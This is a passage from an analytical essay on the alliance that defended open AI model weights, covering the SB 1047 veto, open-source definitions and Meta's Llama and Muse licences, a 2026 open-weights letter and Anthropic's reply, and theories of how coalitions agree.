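The Assembly passed the final bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to using a model's size and cost to decide who needed regulation. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system's use involved critical decisions, sensitive data or a high-risk setting. He wrote that any rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

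He did not mention open source, open weights or the shutdown duty. He came closest to the coalition's argument when he warned about curtailing innovation, but that warning applies to closed models too.

Some of Newsom's reasons for the veto matched what members of the coalition had said. Ng, the signatories of the March letter and Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to focus on how people used AI, and Lofgren and Eshoo had asked for better evidence. But his main objection seemed to lead to stricter treatment of small models, which few members would have welcomed. He also rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California might well need to act without Congress. Lofgren commended the veto anyway, recalled her letters and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom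 for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024)).

A veto message gives the reasons a governor wants to defend in public, so openness may have influenced Newsom even though his message didn't mention it. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li, who had made open source central to her opposition to the bill, would help lead work on new safeguards. Astral Codex Ten suggests that wealthy donors mattered more, naming the investor Ron Conway, who had lobbied against the bill, but it has no direct evidence of what persuaded Newsom. Defenders of open models got the outcome they wanted, but the message is poor evidence that their case for openness persuaded him.

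Senator Scott Wiener's office responded that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". In 2025, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. While the bill was pending, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, but would no longer be required to have that ability.

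## Disagreements over what counts as open, and how the membership changed

The coalition's joint statements never settled what "open" meant, and Mozilla's signers wrote that this debate should not slow anyone down. In October 2024, a month after the veto of SB 1047, the Open Source Initiative published a definition that excluded Llama, the coalition's best-known model. By then, researchers close to some of Mozilla's signers were arguing that large companies could gain power by releasing open models.

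### What a developer can release

A developer can publish one part of a model and keep the rest private. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into weights, code and datasets, and each of these into smaller parts. A developer might release only the finished model's weights, or also copies saved during training. The code might only run the model, or it might also include the programs used to clean the data and train the model. The datasets include the text the model first learned from and any examples of good answers that the developer used later.

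People need different parts of a model for different purposes. A start-up that wants to fine-tune a model for customer service needs little more than the weights and the code for running it. An auditor who suspects that a model passed an exam because the questions were in its training data needs that data, or at least a full list of it. Documentation helps both of them understand what they have. The licence determines what they may legally do with it, and can forbid some people to use weights that anybody can download.

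### Llama's licence and the 2024 definition

The Open Source Initiative based its definition on four freedoms from the free-software movement. People must be able to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer has to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one.

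| Part | What the definition requires | What Meta offered with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free to use, change and share for any purpose | A free download with conditions |
| Code | Everything used to prepare the data, train the system and run it | Code for running and fine-tuning the models, but not everything used in training |
| Training data | Data the developer may legally share, and a detailed description of the rest | A general description |
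| Documentation | Enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system | Technical papers and model descriptions, but not enough to rebuild the model |
| Licence | No limits on who may use the system or for what | Banned uses, and special terms for the largest companies |

The data requirement was the most controversial part of the definition. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the Open Source Initiative explains that some developers are allowed to train on certain data, such as medical records, but not to share it. It asks them to describe those records in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), which promotes open source within organisations, summarise criticism from both sides. The Free Software Foundation would call an application with unreleased medical data non-free, although it thought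 using such an application could be ethically excusable. Other critics found the definition too strict, arguing that people had made thousands of adapted versions of Llama without Meta's training code.

Llama would have failed even without a data requirement. According to Fortune (2023), Meta required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence for Llama 2, which Meta could refuse. Meta kept this condition in later versions, counting users in the month before each release, so a company that passed the threshold afterwards did not need permission for that version. The clause was aimed at a handful of very large existing companies, most of them Meta's competitors.

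Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), any user, such as a publisher, that sued Meta claiming that the model infringed its copyright would lose the right to use it. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gave people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the multimodal models, which process images as well as text. The Open Source Initiative exaggerated this restriction when it claimed in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Meta had excluded Europeans from the model altogether. Europeans could still use the text-only models, and products that other companies had built with the multimodal ones.

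Meta rejected the definition. A spokesperson said that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions did not cover the complexities of current models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). This is a fair point about training data, which has no exact equivalent in ordinary software, but it doesn't explain the limit on large companies, which would disqualify ordinary software from being open source too. The Open Source Initiative had objected to that limit in Llama 2 well before it had a definition for AI.

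The requirement that people can use a system for any purpose was also awkward for members other than Meta. Many AI-ethics researchers wanted developers to forbid harmful uses, and the volunteers who built the open model BLOOM had released it under a licence that did so. When the Open Source Initiative tested its draft definition on existing models, BLOOM did not pass, though it probably would have with different legal terms. EleutherAI's Pythia and T5, an older Google model, passed. Llama 2 and Mixtral failed, although their developers, Meta and Mistral, were two of the coalition's most prominent companies. The organisation did not intend these results as certification.

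### The Columbia Convening

Meta and the Open Source Initiative had looked for common ground in February 2024, when Mozilla and Columbia University invited more than 40 people to the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI. Yann LeCun of Meta, Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative and Mark Surman of Mozilla were among the 16 people who wrote the resulting framework.

They reached agreement by describing openness without defining it. Basdevant and colleagues set out which parts of an AI system a developer can open and what people gain from each, but deliberately listed no requirements. LeCun could therefore point to the parts of Llama that Meta had released, while Maffulli could still say later that they weren't enough. The Open Source Initiative did set requirements in its October definition, which built on Mozilla's and the Linux Foundation's analyses of the parts of an AI system,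 according to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* reports that Mozilla and EleutherAI endorsed the definition.

The framework was more useful to lawmakers than Mozilla's joint statement because it named the things they might ask developers to publish. It also distinguished open models from open systems. A company that turns an open model into a chatbot can add a filter, so the chatbot may be safer than the model alone. This distinction helps in regulating businesses, but not criminals who run the model themselves.

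Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy & Technology all cited the meeting in their comments to NTIA. The meeting had given them a common vocabulary for the consultation, but they still disagreed on whether Llama should be called "open source".

### Whether openness can entrench large companies

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had a deeper objection, which was that openness by itself would not reduce the power of the largest companies. They accepted that the most open systems let people examine AI, reuse it and build on it. They published *Open (For Business)* in August 2023, about ten weeks before Mozilla's statement, and a revised version in Nature in November 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*.

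Their argument starts with what it takes to make and sell a large model: computing power, data, workers to label the data and rate the model's answers, software for building models, and a way to reach customers. A company that releases a model's weights shares the model but keeps most of these resources to itself. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) summarises one part of the argument, that even the most open releases don't democratise research and development because that work still requires a data centre's worth of computing power.

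A start-up that downloads Llama, for example, will often rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to run it. If the start-up does well, the company renting out the computers earns more, and that company may also sell a competing product. The company that releases the model gains too. Many AI developers use PyTorch, a set of programming tools that began at Meta. When outsiders improve such tools or learn to use them, Meta gets better software and potential hires who need little training. Zuckerberg described much the same benefit in his 2024 essay.

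Widder, West and Whittaker also thought companies used the word "open" to influence regulation. People associate the word with volunteers and public benefit, so a large company that calls its model open may get lighter rules intended for a small project. The three researchers did not conclude that models should stay closed. They wanted governments to pursue antitrust enforcement and privacy protection as well, and warned that openness would achieve little without these measures.

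This criticism came from people close to the coalition. Whittaker had co-founded the AI Now Institute, and West was running it with Amba Kak, who signed Mozilla's statement that October. The statement called for independent research and public scrutiny, which Kak could support without contradicting her colleague's doubt that Llama made Meta any less powerful. Surman had voiced a milder version of the same worry when he told senators that companies could use openness as a facade.

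Defenders of openness answered that free models make it easier to compete. The economists whose statement Mozilla published expected new companies to release new products and challenge the dominant companies. They offered no measurements and did not choose among the "many ways to define open source AI". Basdevant and colleagues were closer to the critics. They conceded that the cost of specialised chips could limit who benefits, and that openness did not necessarily stop access and influence from being concentrated in well-funded laboratories.

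A different answer is that openness can be worth having even if it leaves the largest companies just as strong. Lee and colleagues studied discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own computers. Some users, whom they call purists, held to strict definitions of open source, while pragmatists welcomed any release they could use. Users said they chose open models for privacy, reliability and freedom from a provider's restrictions, and these benefits don't depend on who made their chips. But these users had already chosen to run models themselves, and even they complained of a steep learning curve.

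Both sides may be right, because one is mainly discussing competition between models and the other is discussing who controls the resources that every model needs. Free model weights can lower the price of AI while making Nvidia richer. Whether they also weaken Meta depends on what Meta releases and on what terms.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta's policy did not move steadily towards openness or away from it.

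| Release | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers, for noncommercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Public weights; the largest companies needed permission, and nobody could use the model to improve a competing language model |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Public weights; people could use it to improve other models, but had to give them names beginning with "Llama" |
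| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | September 2024 and April 2025 | Much the same terms, but no rights to the multimodal models for people or companies based in the EU |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No public weights; a private preview for selected partners |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Public weights under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Public weights; larger companies need an agreement before selling access |

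The biggest break came in April 2026. According to Claw Times, Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private and planned to sell access to it, though it hoped to open later versions. That plan undercut Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for giving Llama away, which relied on Meta not selling access.

Meta released weights again on 10 August, for a model called Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion weights, and Meta made it by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Glimmer's licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict large companies or ban particular uses, so its terms were freer than those of any Llama model. The licence alone does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which also requires the training code and information about the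 data. To rebuild Glimmer the same way, an outsider would need access to the larger Muse model.

Meta's Muse Glimmer was much smaller than the leading models. Zuckerberg used its release to ask for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

Muse Spark Open, a much larger release, followed on 15 October. Its 816 billion weights take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Many businesses can afford that hardware.

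The licence also became stricter again. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. This clause covers far more companies than the 700-million-user clause, which had affected a few very large companies, but it applies only if they want to offer the model as a service, as Meta itself had begun to do. The Chinese company DeepSeek lets others sell access to its models without any such limit.

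Meta kept its strongest models, called Muse Wonder, behind its API, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark, against 85 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model already available to download, but it did better at choosing and using software tools. Meta was therefore giving away a model that had free competitors while selling models it thought were better, much as Mistral had done since 2024.

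Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* also gives commercial reasons for the return to open weights, namely that running AI had become expensive and companies wanted control of their models. Zuckerberg also argued from principle, saying in September that a balance of power within the industry was essential to keeping AI safe, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He had made a similar case for spreading power in 2024, but Meta's commercial position has been a better guide to what it released.

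Meta had also changed how it handled risk. By October 2026 it had release criteria of the kind the two senators had asked about in 2023, and it said Muse Spark Open had passed them after extra safety training. However, Meta had set the criteria itself and judged its own model against them.

### The July 2026 letter

Meta signed the coalition's largest joint text since 2023 before it returned to open weights. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July. Nvidia's first version had 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*,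 counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

The longer list includes seven organisations that had somebody among the first 82 signatories of Mozilla's statement: Meta, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mistral, Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who had signed for Meta in 2023, had both left the company by the time of the longer list.

Google and OpenAI were the most surprising additions, because in 2023 LeCun had accused leaders of both companies of seeking regulatory capture. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Sam Altman as trying to be on both sides, because OpenAI supported investment in open AI while selling closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not have wanted the government to decide which models companies could offer. In June, the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's closed models off the market. A ban on Chinese weights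 would have removed some of OpenAI's competitors but also set a precedent that officials could use against OpenAI.

Other signatories had simpler interests. Forlini points out that Nvidia gains customers for its chips when more people run open models. Replit, which builds its programming service on other companies' models, hoped that Chinese models would force prices down. These two interests together fit the argument of Widder, West and Whittaker fairly well, since Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, was campaigning for free models that would need chips to run. They also fit the economists' argument that open models help smaller companies compete.

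Mozilla's statement had signatories from the digital-rights groups Center for Democracy & Technology, Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, as well as from AI Now, Creative Commons and the Open Source Initiative. None of these organisations signed the 2026 letter, and neither did any university.

But this does not show that they refused. Mozilla had collected signatures from individuals, who listed their employers, while the 2026 letter was signed by organisations, almost all of them companies. The organisers may never have asked a privacy group. The signatories did include Mozilla, EleutherAI and an advocacy group for start-ups, but these few exceptions are little evidence of who else was invited. Mozilla could still unite companies and campaigners. More than 40 organisations from industry, the open-source community and civil society signed its letter asking EU leaders to use open-source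 AI to reduce Europe's dependence on others, according to Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI*.

The two texts name different values. Mozilla's signers wrote about safety, security and accountability, called openness a "global priority" and mentioned no country. The longer version of NVIDIA's 2026 letter, published by Microsoft, emphasised prosperity, competition, customers' control over their own data and American leadership. It kept the claim that openness can make AI safer and the warning about a few companies controlling AI, but dropped accountability and the offer to help regulators monitor large systems.

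Some of this difference comes from the audience. The 2026 signatories wanted to persuade an administration that worried about China, so they presented open models as good for America, as Andrew Ng had when discussing Europe in 2023. They were also more specific than Mozilla's signers, asking the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

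The 2026 letter's signatories go further than Mozilla's in admitting that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also avoid the earlier dispute over definitions by defending open weights by name, which covers Llama and Muse whether or not they count as open source.

The signatories defend distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, and ask officials to deal separately with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. This position would have been awkward for Meta two years earlier, because its April 2024 licence for Llama 3 prohibited people from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban three months later, and it allows developers to distil Muse Spark Open.

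### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In Anthropic's reply of 27 July, Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

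He opposed a ban on Chinese models because he thought it would address neither of his main fears. He worried most that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. The most dangerous such model might be one the Chinese government kept secret, in which case it would not matter what American companies downloaded. His other fear was that someone would use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He wrote that open models could make this more likely, but that a ban would not stop terrorists, who would ignore it and are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

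He proposed three measures in response to these fears. Export controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation would slow the Chinese laboratories. Mandatory tests would catch dangerous models before release by checking for cyber, biological and alignment risks, the last being the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. He admitted that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.

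The first two measures could still reduce the supply of open models without banning any. Kimi and DeepSeek come from Chinese laboratories, which would probably have less to release if they had fewer chips and could do less distillation. Amodei could reply that he wants this result because of who runs those laboratories, not because they publish weights, but an American start-up that depends on Kimi would lose it whatever his reason.

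He disagreed with the letter mainly about attack and defence. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. The letter focuses mostly on cybersecurity and does not discuss biological weapons.

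Amodei overstated the letter's certainty. Its signatories had written only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they also called for rigorous evaluation and for protections based on demonstrated harm. A signatory could therefore accept the kind of test Amodei wanted but object to making it a condition of release. Amodei wanted tests to determine whether open models pose more risk than closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues had asked researchers to measure something similar in 2024, but Amodei wanted developers to do so before releasing the weights.

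## The values the members had in common

The members of the open-model coalition defended the same policy while disagreeing about much else. Dario Amodei's reply to the July 2026 letter illustrates nearly the opposite case, in which people share values but disagree about a policy. Three theories from law, philosophy and political science explain how alliances like the coalition form, and each sets a different limit on what the members can disagree about.

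### Three theories of agreement

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that judges, who have to decide cases quickly, often agree on who should win and on a narrow reason for it without resolving their disagreements about liberty or equality. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and it happens in politics too. For example, some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure species might yield a medicine. They can all support the same law without settling who is right.

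Sunstein also describes people who agree on a general principle but dispute its consequences, as when they favour racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Mozilla's statement fits this description, because its signatories endorsed openness but not any particular way of managing it. The March 2024 letter to the commerce secretary came closer to an agreement on a result, since its signatories all wanted officials to be cautious about restricting the publication of model weights.

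According to Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), people who disagree about an abstraction usually move to something more particular. The signers of Mozilla's statement instead moved to something more abstract, because they could not agree on particulars such as how developers should release models. This made the statement easy to sign but a poor guide to how the signers would respond to an actual bill.

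*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy two years before the dispute over LLaMA. It proposed that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about much more advanced AI should cooperate where they wanted the same policy. For example, it suggested that both camps could support more caution in publishing research that others might misuse, the first to protect vulnerable people and the second because of the long-term risks of developing advanced AI openly. In 2023, however, several prominent researchers on present harms signed a statement for openness alongside a partner at a16z. They could have supported both openness and caution in publishing, but the episode suggests that Sunstein's theory is better at explaining how unlikely partners agree than at predicting who those partners will be.

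*Bridging the Gap* also warns that such agreements can be brittle, because people who have never examined their differences don't know which new development will divide them. In the worst case it describes, people agree on principles too vague to support any particular policy, and the agreement discourages them from discussing their disagreements. Mozilla's statement came close to this, though its signers admitted that they disagreed.

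The philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked what keeps an agreement stable. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons of their own. In a modus vivendi, they keep to an arrangement only while it suits them, as two hostile states keep a treaty. Rawls's test is whether a group would go on supporting the principles if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test. Both thought rulers should suppress false religion, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough.

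Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, which have to last for generations, so applying his test to a dispute over AI models is a stretch. But it is still useful to ask whether a member would defend open release if its own closed model led the market. A member that would not might still be a reliable ally for years. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, challenges Rawls's view that self-interested reasoning cannot motivate people to cooperate or to moderate their demands.

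The political scientist Paul Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, presents a framework for studying alliances over a decade or more, in a chapter he wrote with Christopher Weible. Their advocacy coalition framework sorts beliefs into three levels:

- **Deep core beliefs** are about life and politics in general, such as whether liberty matters more than equality. People mostly acquire them in childhood and rarely change them.
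- **Policy core beliefs** apply to a whole policy field. They include how serious its problems are, what causes them, and how much authority government should have.
- **Secondary beliefs** are about narrower matters, such as the detailed rules of one programme.

An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work to some degree. Its members can stay together despite disagreements over details, and often despite differences between left and right. A conservative who generally prefers markets, for example, may still want the government to regulate water pollution. Disagreement over the causes of a problem is harder to overcome. In California, commercial and recreational fishers both opposed marine protected areas, but they disagreed about the causes of the problem and split into two subgroups.

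The defenders of open models disagreed about how dangerous AI was and what government should do about it. Under the advocacy coalition framework, they shared too little to count as one coalition if the policy field is AI as a whole. They resembled people around Lake Tahoe who disagree about whether to develop or preserve the land but might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes. If the field is only the release of models, their opposition to limits on weights looks more like a policy core belief, and they would count as a coalition if they also coordinated.

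Sabatier recommends drawing the boundary of a policy subsystem around the institutions in which people deal with each other. NTIA's consultation covered only open weights, and many of the groups asked for much the same thing. California's legislature was working on a general AI safety bill, which Mozilla wanted changed and free-market groups rejected altogether. The field was also very new. According to Garic (2025), in *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*, researchers have long recognised that beliefs in new policy fields are fragmented, fluid and vague, so the framework's predictions for 2023 are less certain than for an older field.

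| Theory | What members must share | What they can disagree about | What would divide them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompletely theorized agreement on a result | The result and a narrow reason for it | Almost any deeper question | A new decision on which their deeper reasons conflict |
| Overlapping consensus | Principles that each member supports on moral grounds | Religion, philosophy and the purpose of life | A member that gives up its moral reasons for supporting the principles |
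| Advocacy coalition framework | Policy core beliefs and some coordination | Details of rules, and often left and right | Disagreement about the problem's causes or the role of government |

### Distrust of concentrated power

Nearly every group in the coalition warned about concentrated power, but they differed over whose power worried them. Mark Surman of Mozilla and his co-author wrote on the organization's blog that a handful of people in a few places were deciding who could use AI and who would benefit from it. They blamed the technology industry and wanted governments to enforce competition law and adopt rules that keep monopolies from forming, as a British digital markets bill was meant to do. The libertarian and free-market think tanks mainly feared the state, which can forbid people to publish a model. The investors at Andreessen Horowitz worried about established competitors that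 get the state to protect them, and Meta worried about Apple and the AI labs that keep their models closed.

Suppose most start-ups came to depend on Llama. A critic of large technology companies, such as Amba Kak, would probably conclude that Meta had become too powerful. An investor would see hundreds of companies with lower costs. A libertarian might see no problem as long as anyone could legally offer an alternative. If the government then broke up Meta, the critic would probably be pleased and the libertarian would probably be alarmed.

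Requiring a licence to develop large models would have worried all the members, because it would have given the state power over who could build AI and would probably have favoured companies that could afford to comply. Surman also objected to companies' proposals that would exempt those same companies or lock in their market position. Groups that disagreed about whether the state or the corporation was more dangerous could all oppose a policy that seemed to strengthen both.

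The members shared a distrust of concentrated power. Someone who trusted a government agency or a few careful laboratories to control the best models would not have shared it. But this distrust gave them a common position only when a proposal would increase the power of both the government and large companies. The coalition was therefore much more united against licensing than on antitrust policy, where the government would use its power against large companies.

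### Belief in public scrutiny

The members also agreed that outsiders should be able to examine AI, but they wanted different responses to what outsiders found. If a researcher discovered that a model gave women worse medical advice than men, Meta would treat the finding as useful for improving the next version. A digital-rights group would want more, such as an explanation from the developer, and an order or a lawsuit if the developer did nothing.

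Surman asked senators for a mechanism to hold companies accountable for whether they fixed the cause of a harm, and said that openness would help regulators trace that cause. Martin Casado compared open source with peer review, a kind of scrutiny that is more about finding flaws than deciding who should be liable for them.

Surman and his co-author also pointed out that openness had already helped people catch serious bugs in AI development tools. Programmers can read the code of those tools, so the example is a better argument for open code than for open weights.

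Support for outside scrutiny set the coalition apart from its opponents less than its members suggested. Seger and colleagues also valued outside oversight, so they proposed special access for auditors. The two sides disagreed about whether people should need approval to examine the models.

### Freedom to build without permission

Investors and free-market groups probably cared most about the freedom to build, and AI-ethics researchers least. Investors did not want start-ups to need permission from a supplier, free-market groups did not want anyone to need it from the government, and open-source organisations thought people should not need it from anyone.

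Some ordinary users shared this value. Lee and colleagues found that people on the forum they studied also valued the chance to experiment, and some wanted to avoid what they saw as censorship by AI companies. An ethics researcher who wants developers to forbid harassment or fake sexual images could hardly support that aim without exceptions.

Surman accepted that every project, open or not, might have to meet "minimum criteria of responsible release". Such criteria would restrict the freedom to build, although he distinguished them from effectively banning open source over hypothetical harms. The licences for BLOOM and Llama also restricted that freedom. The members agreed that some people should not need permission from certain authorities, but they did not agree on which people or authorities.

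### The norms of open science

Of the values the coalition shared, open science had the longest history. Seger and colleagues describe open-sourcing as a "deeply held professional and personal value" for many AI researchers, and note that many of them trained in universities where people expect to publish their work. In 2022, EleutherAI released the weights, training code and data for GPT-NeoX-20B. No one had yet seriously proposed restricting open models, so neither fear of regulation nor a common opponent can explain that release.

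The scientific norm of reproducibility is stricter than the policy the coalition defended. Scientists want to be able to repeat an experiment and get the same result, which for a language model requires the training data and code. Lee and colleagues quote a forum user with research experience who complained that "not a single paper since transformers" was replicable. (The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind modern language models.) Llama only partly met the standard of reproducibility.

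Other forum users answered that older open-source licences never required every part of a program to be open. For example, a program could include icons that nobody else was allowed to copy, if people were free to replace them. These forum users compared a model's weights to such components.

Academics and EleutherAI were the members most clearly committed to open science. Yann LeCun, a scientist and Meta executive, may have shared this value, but Meta did not publish everything that open science requires. The investors mostly used science as a comparison when they argued for security. Open science therefore explains the commitment of some core members very well, but not why a venture capital firm or a libertarian think tank joined them.

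### Values against the other explanations

A group's reason for joining a coalition should have affected how it behaved. A group that joined because of evidence should have waited for studies, said what finding would change its mind, and changed its position when the findings changed. If it joined because of its interests, its position should have changed with its business interests. A group that joined because of its values should have kept its position even when the findings or its business interests changed. Groups that joined because of a common opponent should have worked together while under threat and disagreed afterwards.

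The answers below are partly inferences, since few groups discussed what they would have done in other circumstances.

| Group | Would it have favoured openness without any study of risk? | What finding did it say would matter? | Did it move when facts or interests moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, because open models lowered its costs and its dependence on rivals | By 2026 it had release criteria, which it wrote and applied itself | It kept a model closed in April 2026, when it planned to sell access, and released weights again in August |
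| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, because its start-ups needed models | Data on catastrophic risk, with no clear threshold | It still supported open models in 2026 while investing more in OpenAI |
| Academics such as Kapoor and colleagues | Probably, because they needed models to study | Significant marginal risk | They accepted the evidence on fake sexual images, but wanted to act against specially adapted models and the websites that spread such images |
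| AI-ethics and digital-rights advocates | Probably, because they needed access for audits | Marginal risk, in the March 2024 letter | Little sign that evidence changed their support for openness; Birhane later studied how companies resist regulation |
| Free-market think tanks | Yes, on grounds of free speech and open markets | Actual harm, for which they would punish the offender | R Street still opposed SB 1047 after legislators amended it |
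| Open-source organisations and start-ups | Yes; EleutherAI was publishing models by 2021 | Benefits of restriction that outweigh its costs, in EleutherAI's comment | The Open Source Initiative kept its definition when Meta objected; Mistral kept its strongest model private in 2024 |

Shared evidence is the weakest explanation for what united the members. Every group would probably have favoured some form of openness even if nobody had studied the risks, and members disagreed about those risks, as Andrew Ng and Dawn Song did about extinction. Many members did share the idea of marginal risk, but that is a question to ask about evidence, not a finding. It was also convenient for them, because it left their opponents to supply the answer.

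Self-interest explains the companies' support for open models better than it explains the campaigners'. Meta would have failed Rawls's test in April 2026, and Mistral had arguably failed it two years earlier. This fits a study of offshore oil leasing, cited by Sabatier, in which self-interest mattered more for economic organisations than for ideological groups. However, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative have never had to choose between openness and a profitable closed product. Their consistency fits sincere belief, but it doesn't show what they would do if openness became expensive for them.

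A common opponent explains the timing of the coalition's joint texts better than shared values do. The values were much older than 2023, but the texts appeared only once lawmakers and laboratories were discussing limits. Sabatier uses the term "devil shift" for people's tendency to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are, which makes them afraid of losing and draws them closer to their allies. LeCun's claim that three executives were lobbying on a massive scale looks like an example, because the evidence against two of them was thin. The other side could make the same mistake by treating everyone who defended open weights as a front for Meta.

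People see a proposal's supporters as opponents only if they already dislike something about the proposal. Surman saw Sam Altman's proposed licensing agency as a threat because he feared corporate gatekeepers, and Andreessen did because he feared a government-protected cartel. Someone who trusted both the agency and the companies might have seen it as a sensible safety measure. The common opponent therefore explains when these groups came together, but their values and interests explain why they saw the same people as opponents.

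### The same values on the other side

Many people who wanted restrictions also feared concentrated power and valued outside scrutiny. Seger and colleagues expressed both views, as did Senators Blumenthal and Hawley in their letter about LLaMA. Seger and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratories had closed their models partly for competitive reasons.

A value held on both sides can't explain why people joined one side rather than the other, which is a serious problem for any explanation based on values alone. Suppose 90% of the people who defended open release feared concentrated power, and so did 80% of those who wanted restrictions. Learning that somebody had this fear would multiply the odds that they were a defender by only about 1.1 (90/80). Now suppose 10% of the defenders and 80% of those who wanted restrictions expected models to help terrorists build weapons within a few years.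 Learning that somebody expected this would multiply the odds that they wanted restrictions by eight.

The two sides differed more visibly in their predictions than in their values. Seger and colleagues expected dangerous abilities in the near future, while Ng and a16z thought talk of catastrophe was speculation. The two sides also disagreed about whether open models would help defenders as much as attackers. Seger and colleagues thought openness had been good for most AI development so far, so they would have had little reason to oppose open release if they had expected models to remain about as dangerous as Llama 2.

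### Who has to prove the case

Defenders of the values explanation can reply that nobody knew in 2023 how dangerous models would become, and that under such uncertainty people's choices depend on their values. Someone who is very afraid of concentrated power will want strong evidence before letting a government restrict models, while someone more afraid of irreversible harm will want it before letting a company release one. They could agree about the findings of every study and still recommend different policies.

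Suppose again that withholding a model for a year costs $1 billion in lost benefits and that an attack with it would cost $200 billion. A person who counts only these costs should withhold the model if the chance of an attack is above 1/200, or 0.5%. A second person also cares about keeping power dispersed and considers a year of restriction as bad as losing another $3 billion. For this person the threshold is 4/200, or 2%. If experts can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 1%, the first person could reasonably choose either policy, but the second will favour release anywhere in that range. If better evidence puts the chance at 10%, both will want to withhold the model.

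If this reply is right, values should matter most when the evidence is weak, and people with different values should agree more as it improves. This fits the dispute between Seger and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues fairly well, because they agreed on many facts and disagreed about what to do until more were known. But interests can also raise the standard of evidence people demand. A company that will lose money from a restriction has a reason to ask for strong proof, so a high standard does not show whether values or interests produced it.

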